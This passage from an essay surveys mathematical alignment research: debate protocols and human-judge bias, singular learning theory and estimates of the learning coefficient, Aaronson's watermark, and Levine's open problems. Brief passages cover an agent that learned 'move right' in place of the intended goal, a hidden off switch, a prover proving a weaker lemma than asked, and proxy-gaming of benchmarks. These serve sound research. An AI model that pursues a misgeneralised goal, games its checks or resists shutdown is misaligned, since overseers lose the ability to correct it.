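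Another problem is defining honesty as something weaker than correctness. Current theorems give no guarantee about questions that debate cannot settle, and UK AISI would like one that the system at least gives its real best guess. Its tentative definition requires that a small circuit, even one that can consult the AI, do hardly better than chance at telling correct from incorrect runs of the step-by-step procedure whose result is under debate. Complexity theorists can help clarify this concept without first becoming experts on neural networks.

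The institute funds outside researchers through The Alignment Project, which began with more than £15 million and offers grants of up to £1 million. Simon Marshall, a member of its own staff who came from quantum computing, now works mainly on debate. Irving was the institute's chief scientist before co-founding Resolution, a non-profit with a similar emphasis on theory, in 2026. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they also say that an empirical test can add confidence even to a formal proof about a simplified model. UK AISI likewise expects theorems to be one part of a safety argument, alongside tests of what models do and how they work inside.

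### The human judge

All these theorems model the human as a function that supplies the final answers, and they define truth as whatever follows from those answers. No theorem shows that people's answers are reliable enough to define the truth. If people reliably get some kind of question wrong, a debate can work exactly as proved and still reward the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this specification gap from the start. They pointed to belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and said that whether human judges are adequate is an empirical question.

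One of their suggestions was to take a majority vote among several judges. This helps with random mistakes, but UK AISI warns that people's biases are strongly correlated across judges and over time, so a larger panel may repeat the same error.

Irving has since conceded much of the objection. Debate is a shortcut for a much longer process in which people would answer every small question themselves. He therefore separates two questions. The first is whether that longer process would be safe, even with small changes, and the second is whether training by debate would reproduce it. Systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question "no", and then the theorems about debate don't help. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists "good human input" as a requirement separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments.

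Irving thinks a better protocol could still deal with some kinds of systematic error. UK AISI's alignment team has proposed assuming that people answer some unknown fraction of questions wrongly, and not necessarily at random. The protocol would check whether changing that fraction of answers could reverse the conclusion, and if so it would report uncertainty. For instance, if up to 1% of the 1,000 human judgements behind an answer might be wrong, the system should not sound confident when changing ten of them could reverse the answer.

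The team admits that this is still a big assumption about people, though weaker than before. Somebody would have to estimate the 1%, but researchers can measure error rates only on questions whose answers they already know. Debate is meant for questions they can't yet answer, and people may make more mistakes on those.

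## Singular learning theory, from algebraic geometry to measurements on networks

Singular learning theory is more useful for studying existing networks than theorems about debate, which describe training methods that researchers have yet to make work well. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed it over about twenty years as a branch of statistics. Its main theorem has a complete proof, but applying the theory to a language model takes several further steps that nobody has proved.

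Daniel Murfet did much to start that application. He had spent decades on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that polynomial equations describe. In the podcast interview *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), he says the Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws persuaded him that deep learning might have real scientific content. He then opened Watanabe's book, which applies algebraic geometry to statistics, thought "that can't possibly be true", and put the book away for a while.

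Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student with a background in mathematics, later asked Murfet whether the theory could help with alignment. Murfet at first said no, because the alignment research he could follow as a mathematician, such as Garrabrant's, seemed far from statistics. He changed his mind partly because he had come to expect very capable AI. He had seen his mathematics as a contribution to a larger body of work that might otherwise have to wait decades for it, and he found that harder to care about if a machine would soon produce the same result for a few cents.

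Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden announced the research group Timaeus in October 2023, with an agenda Murfet had established. Murfet gave up a tenured professorship, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. He has directed the group's research since early 2025.

### Many weights, one behaviour

In the simple network f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x), doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves every output unchanged. Infinitely many settings of the weights therefore give the same behaviour. Much of classical statistics assumes that different settings give different predictions. Under that assumption, as data accumulate, the plausible settings form a bell curve that narrows around a single point. Neural networks break the assumption, and statisticians call such models singular.

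The doubling trick works on any such network, so we can infer little from it about what a particular network has learned. Other kinds of freedom in the weights depend on the solution. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Researchers call a solution more degenerate if there are more ways to change its weights without changing the loss, which is the network's average error.

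Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all the settings of the weights, then shifts it towards settings that predict the data well. For a small region around a good solution, the theorem gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n

- F is the region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant that is the same for every region. A region with lower F is more probable.
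- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the loss per example at the solution, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer.
- λ (lambda) is the learning coefficient, which is lower for more degenerate solutions.

The omitted terms grow no faster than log log n. In a regular model, meaning one that satisfies the classical assumptions, λ is half the number of weights at every solution. In a network, λ can be much lower and can vary between solutions.

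Suppose one solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 5, and another has L = 0.10 and λ = 10. If we ignore the smaller terms, the first has lower free energy up to about 4,200 examples. Beyond that, the second has lower free energy, because n grows faster than log n. A Bayesian learner would therefore jump from a simple solution to a more accurate but more complicated one. Murfet wanted to know whether ordinary training makes similar jumps.

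### What λ measures

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ by counting nearby settings of the weights that are almost as good as the solution. For example, if a network has two weights between −1 and 1, a loss of w₁² + w₂² is zero only when both weights are zero. A loss of w₁²w₂² is zero when either weight is zero, so the settings with zero loss form a cross. The table gives the share of all settings with a loss below ε.

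| ε | Loss w₁² + w₂² | Loss w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The first share is πε/4, which shrinks in proportion to ε. The second is √ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which shrinks much more slowly. λ is the power of ε in these formulas, ignoring the logarithm. It is 1 for the first loss, as for any regular model with two weights, and 1/2 for the second.

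This also explains where λ log n comes from. After n examples, a Bayesian learner has mostly ruled out settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. Setting ε = 1/n leaves a share of roughly (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

### Estimating λ for a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ this way for a large network. Murfet recalls that working it out for a single type of model could occupy a doctoral student and required serious algebraic geometry. Lau and colleagues instead estimate it around the solution that training has found, and call the quantity the local learning coefficient. The estimate takes four steps:

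1. Record the loss at the trained weights.
2. Change all the weights slightly by combining an ordinary training step, a pull back towards the starting point and some random noise.
3. Repeat this many times and average the loss along the way.
4. Subtract the original loss and multiply by n/log n.

If the weights can move far without raising the loss much, the estimate is low. For the loss w₁² + w₂², an ideal version of this random walk would raise the loss by (log n)/n on average, and multiplying that by n/(log n) would give the correct value, 1.

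The theory requires the sampler to visit parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability, and nobody has shown that it does so in a large network. Murfet doubts that anyone will ever describe the posterior distribution accurately, and at first he was "extremely pessimistic" about estimating λ at scale. He now suspects that λ depends only on features of the distribution that even a crude sampler can detect.

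Researchers can check the estimates against exact values of λ in deep linear networks, which leave out the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but its loss has a complicated geometry. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived the exact values, and Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched them in networks with up to 100 million weights, even at solutions found by ordinary training.

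This is good evidence that the sampler can work, but linear networks are an easy case because they are less degenerate than ordinary ones. Murfet told Filan that for language models "we have basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate. No experiment reveals a language model's true λ, whereas the Alignment Research Center can test its unproved estimates of a network's average output by running the network.

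Murfet trusts changes in the estimate of λ more than the estimate itself. Lau and colleagues compared estimates for an image classifier trained with different settings. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples gave lower estimates of λ and higher accuracy on new images, even though training loss fell to about zero in most runs.

### Stages in the training of two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether changes in λ reveal when a network acquires new abilities. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights, and a smaller transformer with about 50,000 weights on a mathematical task. They estimated λ at many points during training, marked a stage boundary wherever the λ curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in what each network did and how it worked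 inside. Each run had five stages, and the table describes those of the language model.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which word fragments tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began using the order of the text |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the preceding fragment |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and copy what came next |
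| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the team could find |

An attention head is a part of the network that retrieves information from elsewhere in the text. Together, the heads in the third and fourth stages let the model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. Other researchers had already identified this mechanism, so the team knew what to look for.

The smaller transformer saw input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule, then had to predict the output for a new input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best guess without them. By step 40,000 it had learned to infer the rule. Over the next 280,000 steps it improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimate of λ fell sharply over the same period, as many weights in one of the network's last operations went to zero. The team found no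 significant change in the fifth stage.

The loss curve hardly shows these boundaries. Murfet said that inferring them from its small bumps alone would have felt like reading tea leaves. In the smaller transformer, the usual measures of curvature did not reveal them either. Runs from other random starting points divided in similar ways, but the evidence is weaker because the team drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that fitted them. A network changes in so many ways during training that such a search will often find something.

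Hoogland and colleagues call the result preliminary and say that nobody has yet established a causal link. A later version of the paper replaced "Drives" in the title with "and". The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, but they estimated it throughout training. They justify this partly by the stability of the estimates.

The falls in λ are harder to explain. The jumps in the example above go to solutions with higher λ, but the language model's estimated λ fell in its third stage, and the smaller transformer's fell for most of its training. A fall in λ at constant loss would reduce free energy too, so the falls don't contradict Watanabe's formula. But Hoogland and colleagues say no existing theory of how networks develop accounts for them.

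### Larger models and finer measurements

It is unclear whether very large models go through similar stages. Murfet reported preliminary signs of them in GPT-2 Small, a language model with more than 100 million weights. He points out that a large model learns many things at once, so it may be memorising the names of US presidents while an unrelated mechanism forms, and its overall loss never levels off. Researchers at Timaeus therefore also estimate λ for one part of a network at a time, holding the other weights fixed.

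In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had extended its main techniques to models with billions of weights, removing its chief worry about whether they were practical. This doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. As a separate check, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress each model, for example by storing its weights less precisely. Most of their experiments used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The two measures were closely related. Compression does not depend on Bayesian learning, so this supports treating the estimate as a measure of complexity, but it doesn't reveal the true λ. The team also left out later stages of training because the original runs had apparently become unstable.

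A newer measurement, called a susceptibility, connects parts of a network to its training data. Baker and colleagues (2025) define it in *Structural Inference* as the rate at which some property of a network would respond to a small change in the data. An example is how much the complexity of a particular attention head would change if the data contained slightly more computer code. Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that a result from physics expresses this rate as a covariance, which researchers can estimate from the same kind of random walk, without retraining the network.

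In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Murfet and colleagues (2026) combined a theorem about susceptibilities with measurements on the smallest Pythia model. They measured how 32 parts of the model would respond if particular word fragments became more common in particular contexts, and sorted the responses into 510 clusters. They then repeated the analysis with a bell curve, roughly the approximation used in classical statistics, in place of the random walk. This gave 288 clusters, and a single pattern accounted for 87% of the variation, up from 71%. They conclude that the bell-curve version is inferior in many ways. The comparison suggests that the classical approximation loses information, although having more clusters isn't necessarily better.

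*Patterning* (2026) addresses the reverse question of which changes to the training data would produce a desired internal structure. In November 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* applied the theory to much larger models. Its funders included the US National Science Foundation and Google.

### Skalse's criticism

By 2023 some people in AI safety believed that singular learning theory explained why neural networks generalise, or do well on examples they haven't seen. A large network can memorise images with random labels, so it could also fit real data in ways that fail on new images, but training usually finds a solution that works on them too. The popular explanation was that Bayesian learning favours low λ, low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalise.

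Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on generalisation, attacked the middle step in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which he published in November 2023. He described a machine with 15 weights that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the machine sees one example, where x = 1 and the output is 1. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit, and most people would call the first simpler. But the machine can produce x⁴ in more ways. For instance, x⁴ needs the last term to vanish, which happens if any one of its five weights is zero, whereas f(x) = 1 needs all five to multiply to exactly 1. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lower λ and that the machine favors the more complicated function.

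Skalse's example doesn't quite work as he describes it. Given enough data to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its target is 0 or 1, so λ = 5/2 for both functions and x⁴ has the advantage only in the log log n term. A smaller machine, f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, does work. Near x⁴ the loss behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, while near f(x) = 1 it behaves like a sum of two squares, so λ = 1. Murfet was also unsure about the λ values in Skalse's example, but agreed that some simple model would have the property Skalse wanted.

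This correction doesn't undermine Skalse's broader argument. Watanabe's theorem applies to badly designed polynomial machines as well as to neural networks, so it can't by itself explain why networks do better. Skalse thought that low λ probably goes with simplicity in networks, but he attributed this to how their weights translate into functions. He argued that anyone who understood this would no longer need singular learning theory to explain generalisation. He also pointed out that with unlimited data, older theories already explain why learning works.

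Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the theory does apply to generalisation. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, beyond the unavoidable minimum, is about λ/n when n is large. λ also depends on how weights translate into functions, contrary to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores that relationship. This is a fair correction, but Forré acknowledged that people seldom train networks in a Bayesian way and often care about other kinds of error.

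In the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet distinguished two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, which he thought the theory came close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data, and he said existing results were "far from" an answer. He had met people who believed the theory had answered the second question, and he accepted that popular accounts had encouraged this belief. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism, and later added a note to his post saying that Murfet had clarified his point very well.

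Murfet said he now saw the theory's value as helping researchers understand how structure emerges during training, and Skalse agreed that it could. As with the power-seeking theorems, a proved theorem had made a much less certain explanation sound established. Here, though, the theory's leading advocate conceded the point publicly in the same discussion.

### Working ahead of the proofs

Murfet says he no longer waits for certain proofs, mainly a proof that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning. He told Filan that moving from one to the other "is not a theoretically justified step", and he doesn't expect anyone to justify it soon. In a small network that compresses data, he and his colleagues found that both kinds of learning went through sudden transitions. If estimates of λ keep matching structures identified by other means, he expects the missing proof to seem "a little bit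 academic". Mathematicians like him would still try to find it, but he doesn't think its absence blocks progress.

His defence is that λ is meaningful in itself because it measures how the loss responds when the weights change. That justifies using the estimate to detect changes during training, but not to predict which of two solutions training will reach, because that prediction relies on the unproved link.

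Murfet also treats the theorem's assumption of unlimited data as a matter for experiment, "not something that is settled at the blackboard". In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem but warns that, with finite data, its approximation could be badly wrong in a network with many weights. The theorem also depends on exact degeneracy. Adding a millionth of w₁² + w₂² to the loss w₁²w₂² changes λ at the minimum from 1/2 to 1. This change would barely affect a learner with only a few thousand examples, so the exact value of λ would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

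The connection to alignment is less developed than the measurements. Murfet starts from Soares's worry that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Developers mostly try to make models behave well by adjusting their training data. Patterns that explain much of the data, such as arithmetic, may become more firmly established in a network than the behaviour developers add, so that behaviour might break first when circumstances change. Murfet hopes that geometric measurements will eventually show which structures are robust and which are fragile. In 2024 he said that this would require new quantities besides λ, and that it was hard to say exactly how they would help with alignment.

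## Mathematicians who changed field, and what AI-written proofs change

Murfet brought an existing theory to alignment, but Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had to look for a question first. He had known people in AI safety for years, and Christiano had once been his student, but he had stayed out of the field because he couldn't see problems in it that either a proof or an experiment would settle. In 2022 he took a one-year leave, later extended to two, to join OpenAI and find out what complexity theory could contribute.

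In a lecture that November, Aaronson described his regular calls with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever encouraged Aaronson's concrete projects, but said he really wanted a mathematical definition of goodness, or an account in complexity theory of what it would mean for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it. His main project was a way to tell whether a language model had written a text.

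### A watermark that leaves the odds alone

A language model gives every possible next word a probability p, and a program then picks one word at random. Aaronson replaced the random pick with one that only looks random. A secret key and the last few words of the text determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word, and the program picks the word with the largest r^(1/p). To anyone without the key, the values of r look like independent random draws.

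A raffle shows why this respects the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7, "grey" 0.2 and "green" 0.1. Blue gets seven tickets, grey two and green one. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, and the highest number wins. Every ticket has the same chance, so blue wins 70% of the time. Blue's best ticket is below x only if all seven are, which has probability x⁷. A single random number r gives the same odds, because r^(1/7) is below x exactly when r is below x⁷. So each word needs only one random number r, with a score of r^(1/7) for blue, r^(1/2) for grey and r for green. Raising all three scores to the tenth power doesn't change which is largest, and it turns them into r^(1/0.7), r^(1/0.2) and r^(1/0.1), the scores in Aaronson's rule.

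In general, a word with probability p has a score in a tiny interval of width dx around x with probability p·x^(p−1)·dx. All the other scores are below x with probability x^(1−p), because the other words' probabilities add up to 1−p. The probability that both happen is the product, which is p·dx whatever x is. Adding this up from x = 0 to x = 1 gives p.

Anyone with the key can later recalculate r for each word of a text, without access to the model. In ordinary writing r averages 1/2, while in watermarked text it averages 1/(1+p), which is 2/3 for words that had an even chance of being picked. Over 100 such words, an average of 2/3 is almost six standard deviations above 1/2. Words that were certain to be picked carry no signal, so real text needs more than 100 words, and OpenAI's prototype needed a few hundred tokens (word fragments). The theorem averages over keys, but with one fixed key,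 the same few preceding words always produce the same values of r. The signal also fades as the wording changes.

OpenAI had not released the watermark when Aaronson left in 2024, although Google has since used a related method in its Gemini models.

The need for a definable problem probably influenced Aaronson's choice to work on watermarking. "Keep the word probabilities the same, and let whoever holds the key recognise the text" is a complete specification in a way that "love humanity" is not. But a watermark helps against cheating and propaganda, and has little to do with whether a model pursues what people intend. In the same lecture, Aaronson sketched ideas closer to alignment, such as a hidden off switch that an AI could not find in its own weights and a theory of learning in places where one mistake can be fatal, but he had less to report on them. His watermarking work made no progress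 on Sutskever's question, but it's hard to call the choice a mistake, because two years spent on that question might well have produced nothing.

### Tsimerman's two announcements

By 2026 mathematicians had a new reason to change field, because AI had started doing their work. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal on 23 July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety.

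Shortly before, in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared he would be preparing them for a career that might not exist. He thought mathematicians could help explain how systems of AI agents behave, and could prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. He said the stakes are so high that "we need a very high level of assurance".

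A proof can give that assurance only once somebody has written down what "unintended" covers. Tsimerman was more specific in an interview with *New Scientist*, which Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports in Hungarian. He said that developers currently ask a model to be good, check whether it is, and more or less stop there if it stays good for long enough. He would rather build stricter procedures under which a model cannot carry out certain operations until some other condition holds, though he admitted that this is much easier said than done. He also wanted government and international bodies to examine every model before its release.

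Part of this suits formal proof well. Engineers can prove claims about the ordinary software around a model, such as "No payment leaves the account until a person has approved it", without knowing anything about the model's network. Somebody still has to decide which operations to restrict, and no such proof prevents a model from persuading a person to approve something harmful.

Tsimerman had told the *Toronto Star* that the best place for this work was inside a machine-learning lab, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. By September he had changed his mind. Jackson's interview with him, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that instead of taking the OpenAI job he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Critch, who had proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The non-profit is hiring dozens of theorists from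 mathematics, computer science and physics, and plans to work with OpenAI and other labs. Its first research semester begins in January 2027. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million. Under its earlier name, the funder had doubted the value of MIRI's mathematics. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, quotes the institute's aim of developing "precise, robust, and reusable methods" to quantify AI's risks.

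Tsimerman's training suggests what a mathematician might bring to such a place. After eight months of reading theory as a graduate student, he begged his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for a problem. Sarnak gave him one he could solve and then a series that he mostly couldn't, so that he would learn what makes hard problems hard. That skill ought to be useful in alignment, although Sarnak could always state the problem, which may not be possible there.

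### Levine's open problems

Levine has tried to give newcomers problems that are already stated. His September 2026 survey is organized by branch of mathematics, so readers can turn straight to their own, and it includes eight open problems that require no experience of AI safety. He wants AI to be legible, steerable and cooperative. He chose these dry words because he thinks mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure all three properties. He concedes that many safety researchers feel the words leave out something essential.

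One problem starts from an experiment on a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, it became clear that the trained agent had learned to move right, not to reach the coin. Levine reduces the game to a line. If the coin is always at the right, "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the training data equally well. Suppose instead that the coin is somewhere random in a fraction ε of training runs. The problem is to determine how likely a small network is to follow the wrong rule when the two disagree. There is a theorem for linear policies, the simplest kind, and the answer depends on how the positions are encoded as numbers, not on the random starting weights. For networks of finite width, the question is open for every ε, even with a layer of only two neurons.

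This is a small example of deconfusion, because it turns the question "Will it learn the goal we meant?" into a probability that somebody could calculate. But the example is very different from a language model, whose designers can't list the rules that would fit its training data.

Another problem is how to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between treatments A and B, and a hidden condition determines which one can work. Experimenters vary the share α of cases in which A can work and record the value at which the agent switches treatments. If A cures a patient with probability a when it can work, and B does so with probability b, an agent that wants cures should be indifferent when aα = b(1−α). An agent that switches at α = 1/3 therefore believes that A works twice as well as B.

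Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a general version. If an agent does nearly as well as possible across a large family of such changes, an observer who knows its goal can recover an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices alone. Levine asks how many experiments this takes if each one shows only a single choice. The theorem assumes the observer knows the agent's goal, which is what alignment researchers most want to find out. The agent that switches at 1/3 might instead think the treatments are equally good and care twice as much about cures by A. Levine points out that nobody can recover both goal and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions.

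A third problem concerns the step from Bayesian learning to ordinary training, which Murfet could not justify. In deep linear networks, the loss can stay nearly flat for long stretches between sudden drops. Levine asks whether some version of the learning coefficient λ rises as the loss falls. Part of the problem is finding the right version, because the flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the usual definition of λ doesn't apply.

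Levine also gives an example of a correct proof that falls short of what a mathematician needs. He imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities, whose designers define success as either producing a proof that a computer can check or answering "unknown". They choose a benchmark, train the tool, test it and release it. A mathematician then asks for a lemma and gets a valid formal proof of a weaker statement than the one intended. Someone who needs x² + y² ≥ 2xy for all real numbers might get a proof that covers only positive ones. Levine attributes this to a gap in the definition of the desired behaviour. Later stages can cause other failures, for example if the benchmark is full of short template problems or the training examples rarely include a zero denominator.

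A mathematician would fairly quickly notice an inequality weaker than the intended one, because both can be stated exactly. A weak theorem about honesty would be harder to spot, because the intended property is harder to state exactly.

Anthropic's model Fable wrote about 200 pages of the problems one night in July 2026, while Levine was asleep. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The ones that passed went into a public repository called Math for AI Safety, or MAIS, which also accepts solutions, corrections and new problems. So even well-posed questions are no longer scarce. Judging which answers would matter for a real system is much harder, and a model's opinion that a problem is plausibly relevant is weak evidence that its solution would matter.

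### Taste, helplessness and what newcomers unlearned

Xiaoyu He, a mathematician who writes as alkjash, thinks his colleagues are well suited to that kind of judgement. In a set of answers to mathematicians considering alignment work, he says language models can now handle the matrix multiplication. He cites the view that people mainly add "research taste", the ability to choose the right questions and introduce the most aesthetic formalisations, and writes that "there's nobody with better taste than mathematicians".

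This is probably too generous. Mathematicians develop taste by finding out which of their hunches lead to proofs, and they get little of that feedback in alignment research. An elegant formalisation can also be the wrong one. FairBot is as elegant as anything in the field, and a decade later it's still unclear whether anyone should want AI systems to cooperate that way.

He also says mathematicians have a "deep learned helplessness" about acting in the real world, because their training confines them to a narrow sandbox. In graduate school it occurred to him that he could do more for mathematics as a personal assistant to his much more brilliant adviser than by proving theorems himself. Few students are encouraged to think that way. He compares the helplessness to heavy training weights, and has seen mathematicians do extremely well once they take them off.

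He may be underrating another habit, that of judging his own progress. He recalls doing much of his best mathematics in an empty room, free of slow and noisy feedback from other people, but in alignment that kind of feedback is often all there is. Murfet had to give up something similar when he stopped waiting for a proof that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning.

Some newcomers have found alignment theory less abstract than they expected. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a statistical physicist's account of a two-week visit. The physicist had liked ARC's early idea of getting an AI to report what it knows, but had trouble turning it into experiments, and knew the group's reputation for being unusually abstract. The problems turned out to be "astonishingly concrete". People argued about combinatorics at a whiteboard, much as they would in a university computer science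 lab, except that nobody was solving the problems for their own sake.

The visitor's host was Mike Winer, another physicist. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a *New York Times* story, says Winer gave up a promising career in physics for ARC in 2024. It describes him covering a whiteboard with equations for visitors from UC Berkeley, then asking whether any of it made sense. Nobody answered, so he started again by explaining what ARC was trying to achieve and why he was afraid. One visitor, a postdoctoral researcher in statistics, said AI was solving in hours problems he had expected to work on for years. Winer said he had been through that too and that it hurts your pride, but he was far more worried that he and everyone he knew would die.

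Most of these accounts come from people who liked what they found. Matolcsi's account helps correct for this, because he spent over a year at ARC and left unconvinced.

### When proofs are cheap

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that some ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consists of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote his essay soon after the release, no one had publicly said they had read all of it.

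Gamburd contrasts this with work on a related problem that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had finished in August, also with help from AI. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone. Gamburd argues that a certificate from a proof checker shows only that the proof's steps are valid. He expects AI to produce proofs that no person could follow in a lifetime, because training rewards proofs that pass the checker, whether or not anyone can understand them.

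Three days after the release, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists made a related complaint in a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. This is an example of Goodhart's law in mathematics. The essay *Math after AI* suggests that the proxy caught on because solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something new and interesting. Solving problems was a good proxy for understanding while only people who understood a subject could solve its hardest problems.

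In alignment, how much it matters that people understand a proof depends on what the theorem is for. An image classifier's certificate protects the user just as well if nobody understands the proof, as long as the statement is right. But MIRI wanted its theorems to clear up confusion, and a half-million-line proof that nobody has read would clear up very little. Thurston's complaint about his own early theorems applies even more strongly to such a proof.

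Either way, people have to read the statement. In a project described in Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, AI writes most of the proofs, while people read a short article and a Lean file of definitions and statements, along with some small "sanity check" lemmas. A program called Comparator then verifies that the proofs match that file.

The sanity checks matter because they can expose faulty definitions. Suppose somebody defines a "trustworthy" agent so strictly that no program qualifies. Then "every trustworthy agent accepts being shut down" and "every trustworthy agent resists being shut down" are both theorems. A strong prover would find a proof of either one, and Lean would accept it. Asking the prover to show that at least one trustworthy agent exists would expose the mistake. Better provers are more likely to find loopholes in a definition, so careless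 definitions become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. The project's other ideas include testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formalisations.

Strong provers can also help to repair definitions. A theorist who proposes a definition can immediately ask a prover for its strangest consequences. Gamburd quotes Gowers's observation from August that AI's successes in mathematics had mostly been counterexamples, found by exploring paths that people would think unpromising. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and released in November, has since shown that AI can do much more, but a young theory most needs counterexamples. It took three theorists to find the error in the first definition of stability for prover-estimator debate. Sol found the gap in Critch's theorem while doing something else.

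AI has not yet supplied a concept that reorganises the field. UK AISI suspects that formalising some intuitive ideas in AI security could make hopeless problems approachable, as entropy did for information theory. Claude Shannon's definition of entropy takes one line, but the hard part was seeing that it was the right quantity, which a proof checker would not have shown. AI may soon be able to do this kind of work too. *Math after AI* warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

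### The second chance

One forecast in early 2025 was that theoretical alignment would get a "second chance". The early mathematical programmes had moved too slowly to keep up with machine learning, but if AI could soon do years of theorem-proving in weeks, some of that work might be finished in time.

The forecast about proof was right, and AI has advanced further at it than most mathematicians expected. Alignment theory has gained less so far, mostly on questions that somebody had already made precise. AI agents wrote most of the Lean library on FairBot and similar programs, and AI repaired a theorem and generated a long list of problems. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture has an exact statement but remains open, and a prover can't start on the matching sampling principle until somebody defines "mechanistic".

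It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since provers this strong are only months old. But theorists may not have long to use them. Christiano expects AI to begin automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, with much faster progress within the next year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The provers would then be speeding up the development of the systems that theorists are trying to understand.

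### Doubts about recruiting mathematicians

The best-informed doubts appeared in the comments on Xiaoyu He's July 2026 post, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. A year earlier, colleagues had responded to his warnings about AI with incredulous stares. Now they also asked him what they should do, and he had no good answer. He wrote that leading mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having thought about the risk of extinction for five minutes.

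One reply said that many of the central problems are either ill-defined or intractable. Researchers have tried to prove theorems about what programs will do since MIRI's early work, but programs in general are so varied and complicated that it's hard to prove much about them. Researchers in computability theory make progress by working where there is enough structure. Decision theory has an example of an ill-defined problem. An agent might want to reason, "If my program returned 5, I would do better than if it returned 3." If the program does return 3, that is a mathematical fact, and in ordinary logic anything follows from supposing otherwise. Researchers would like an account of such suppositions, but the things they want to describe don't exist, so it takes philosophy to say what properties they should have. A working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these questions agreed.

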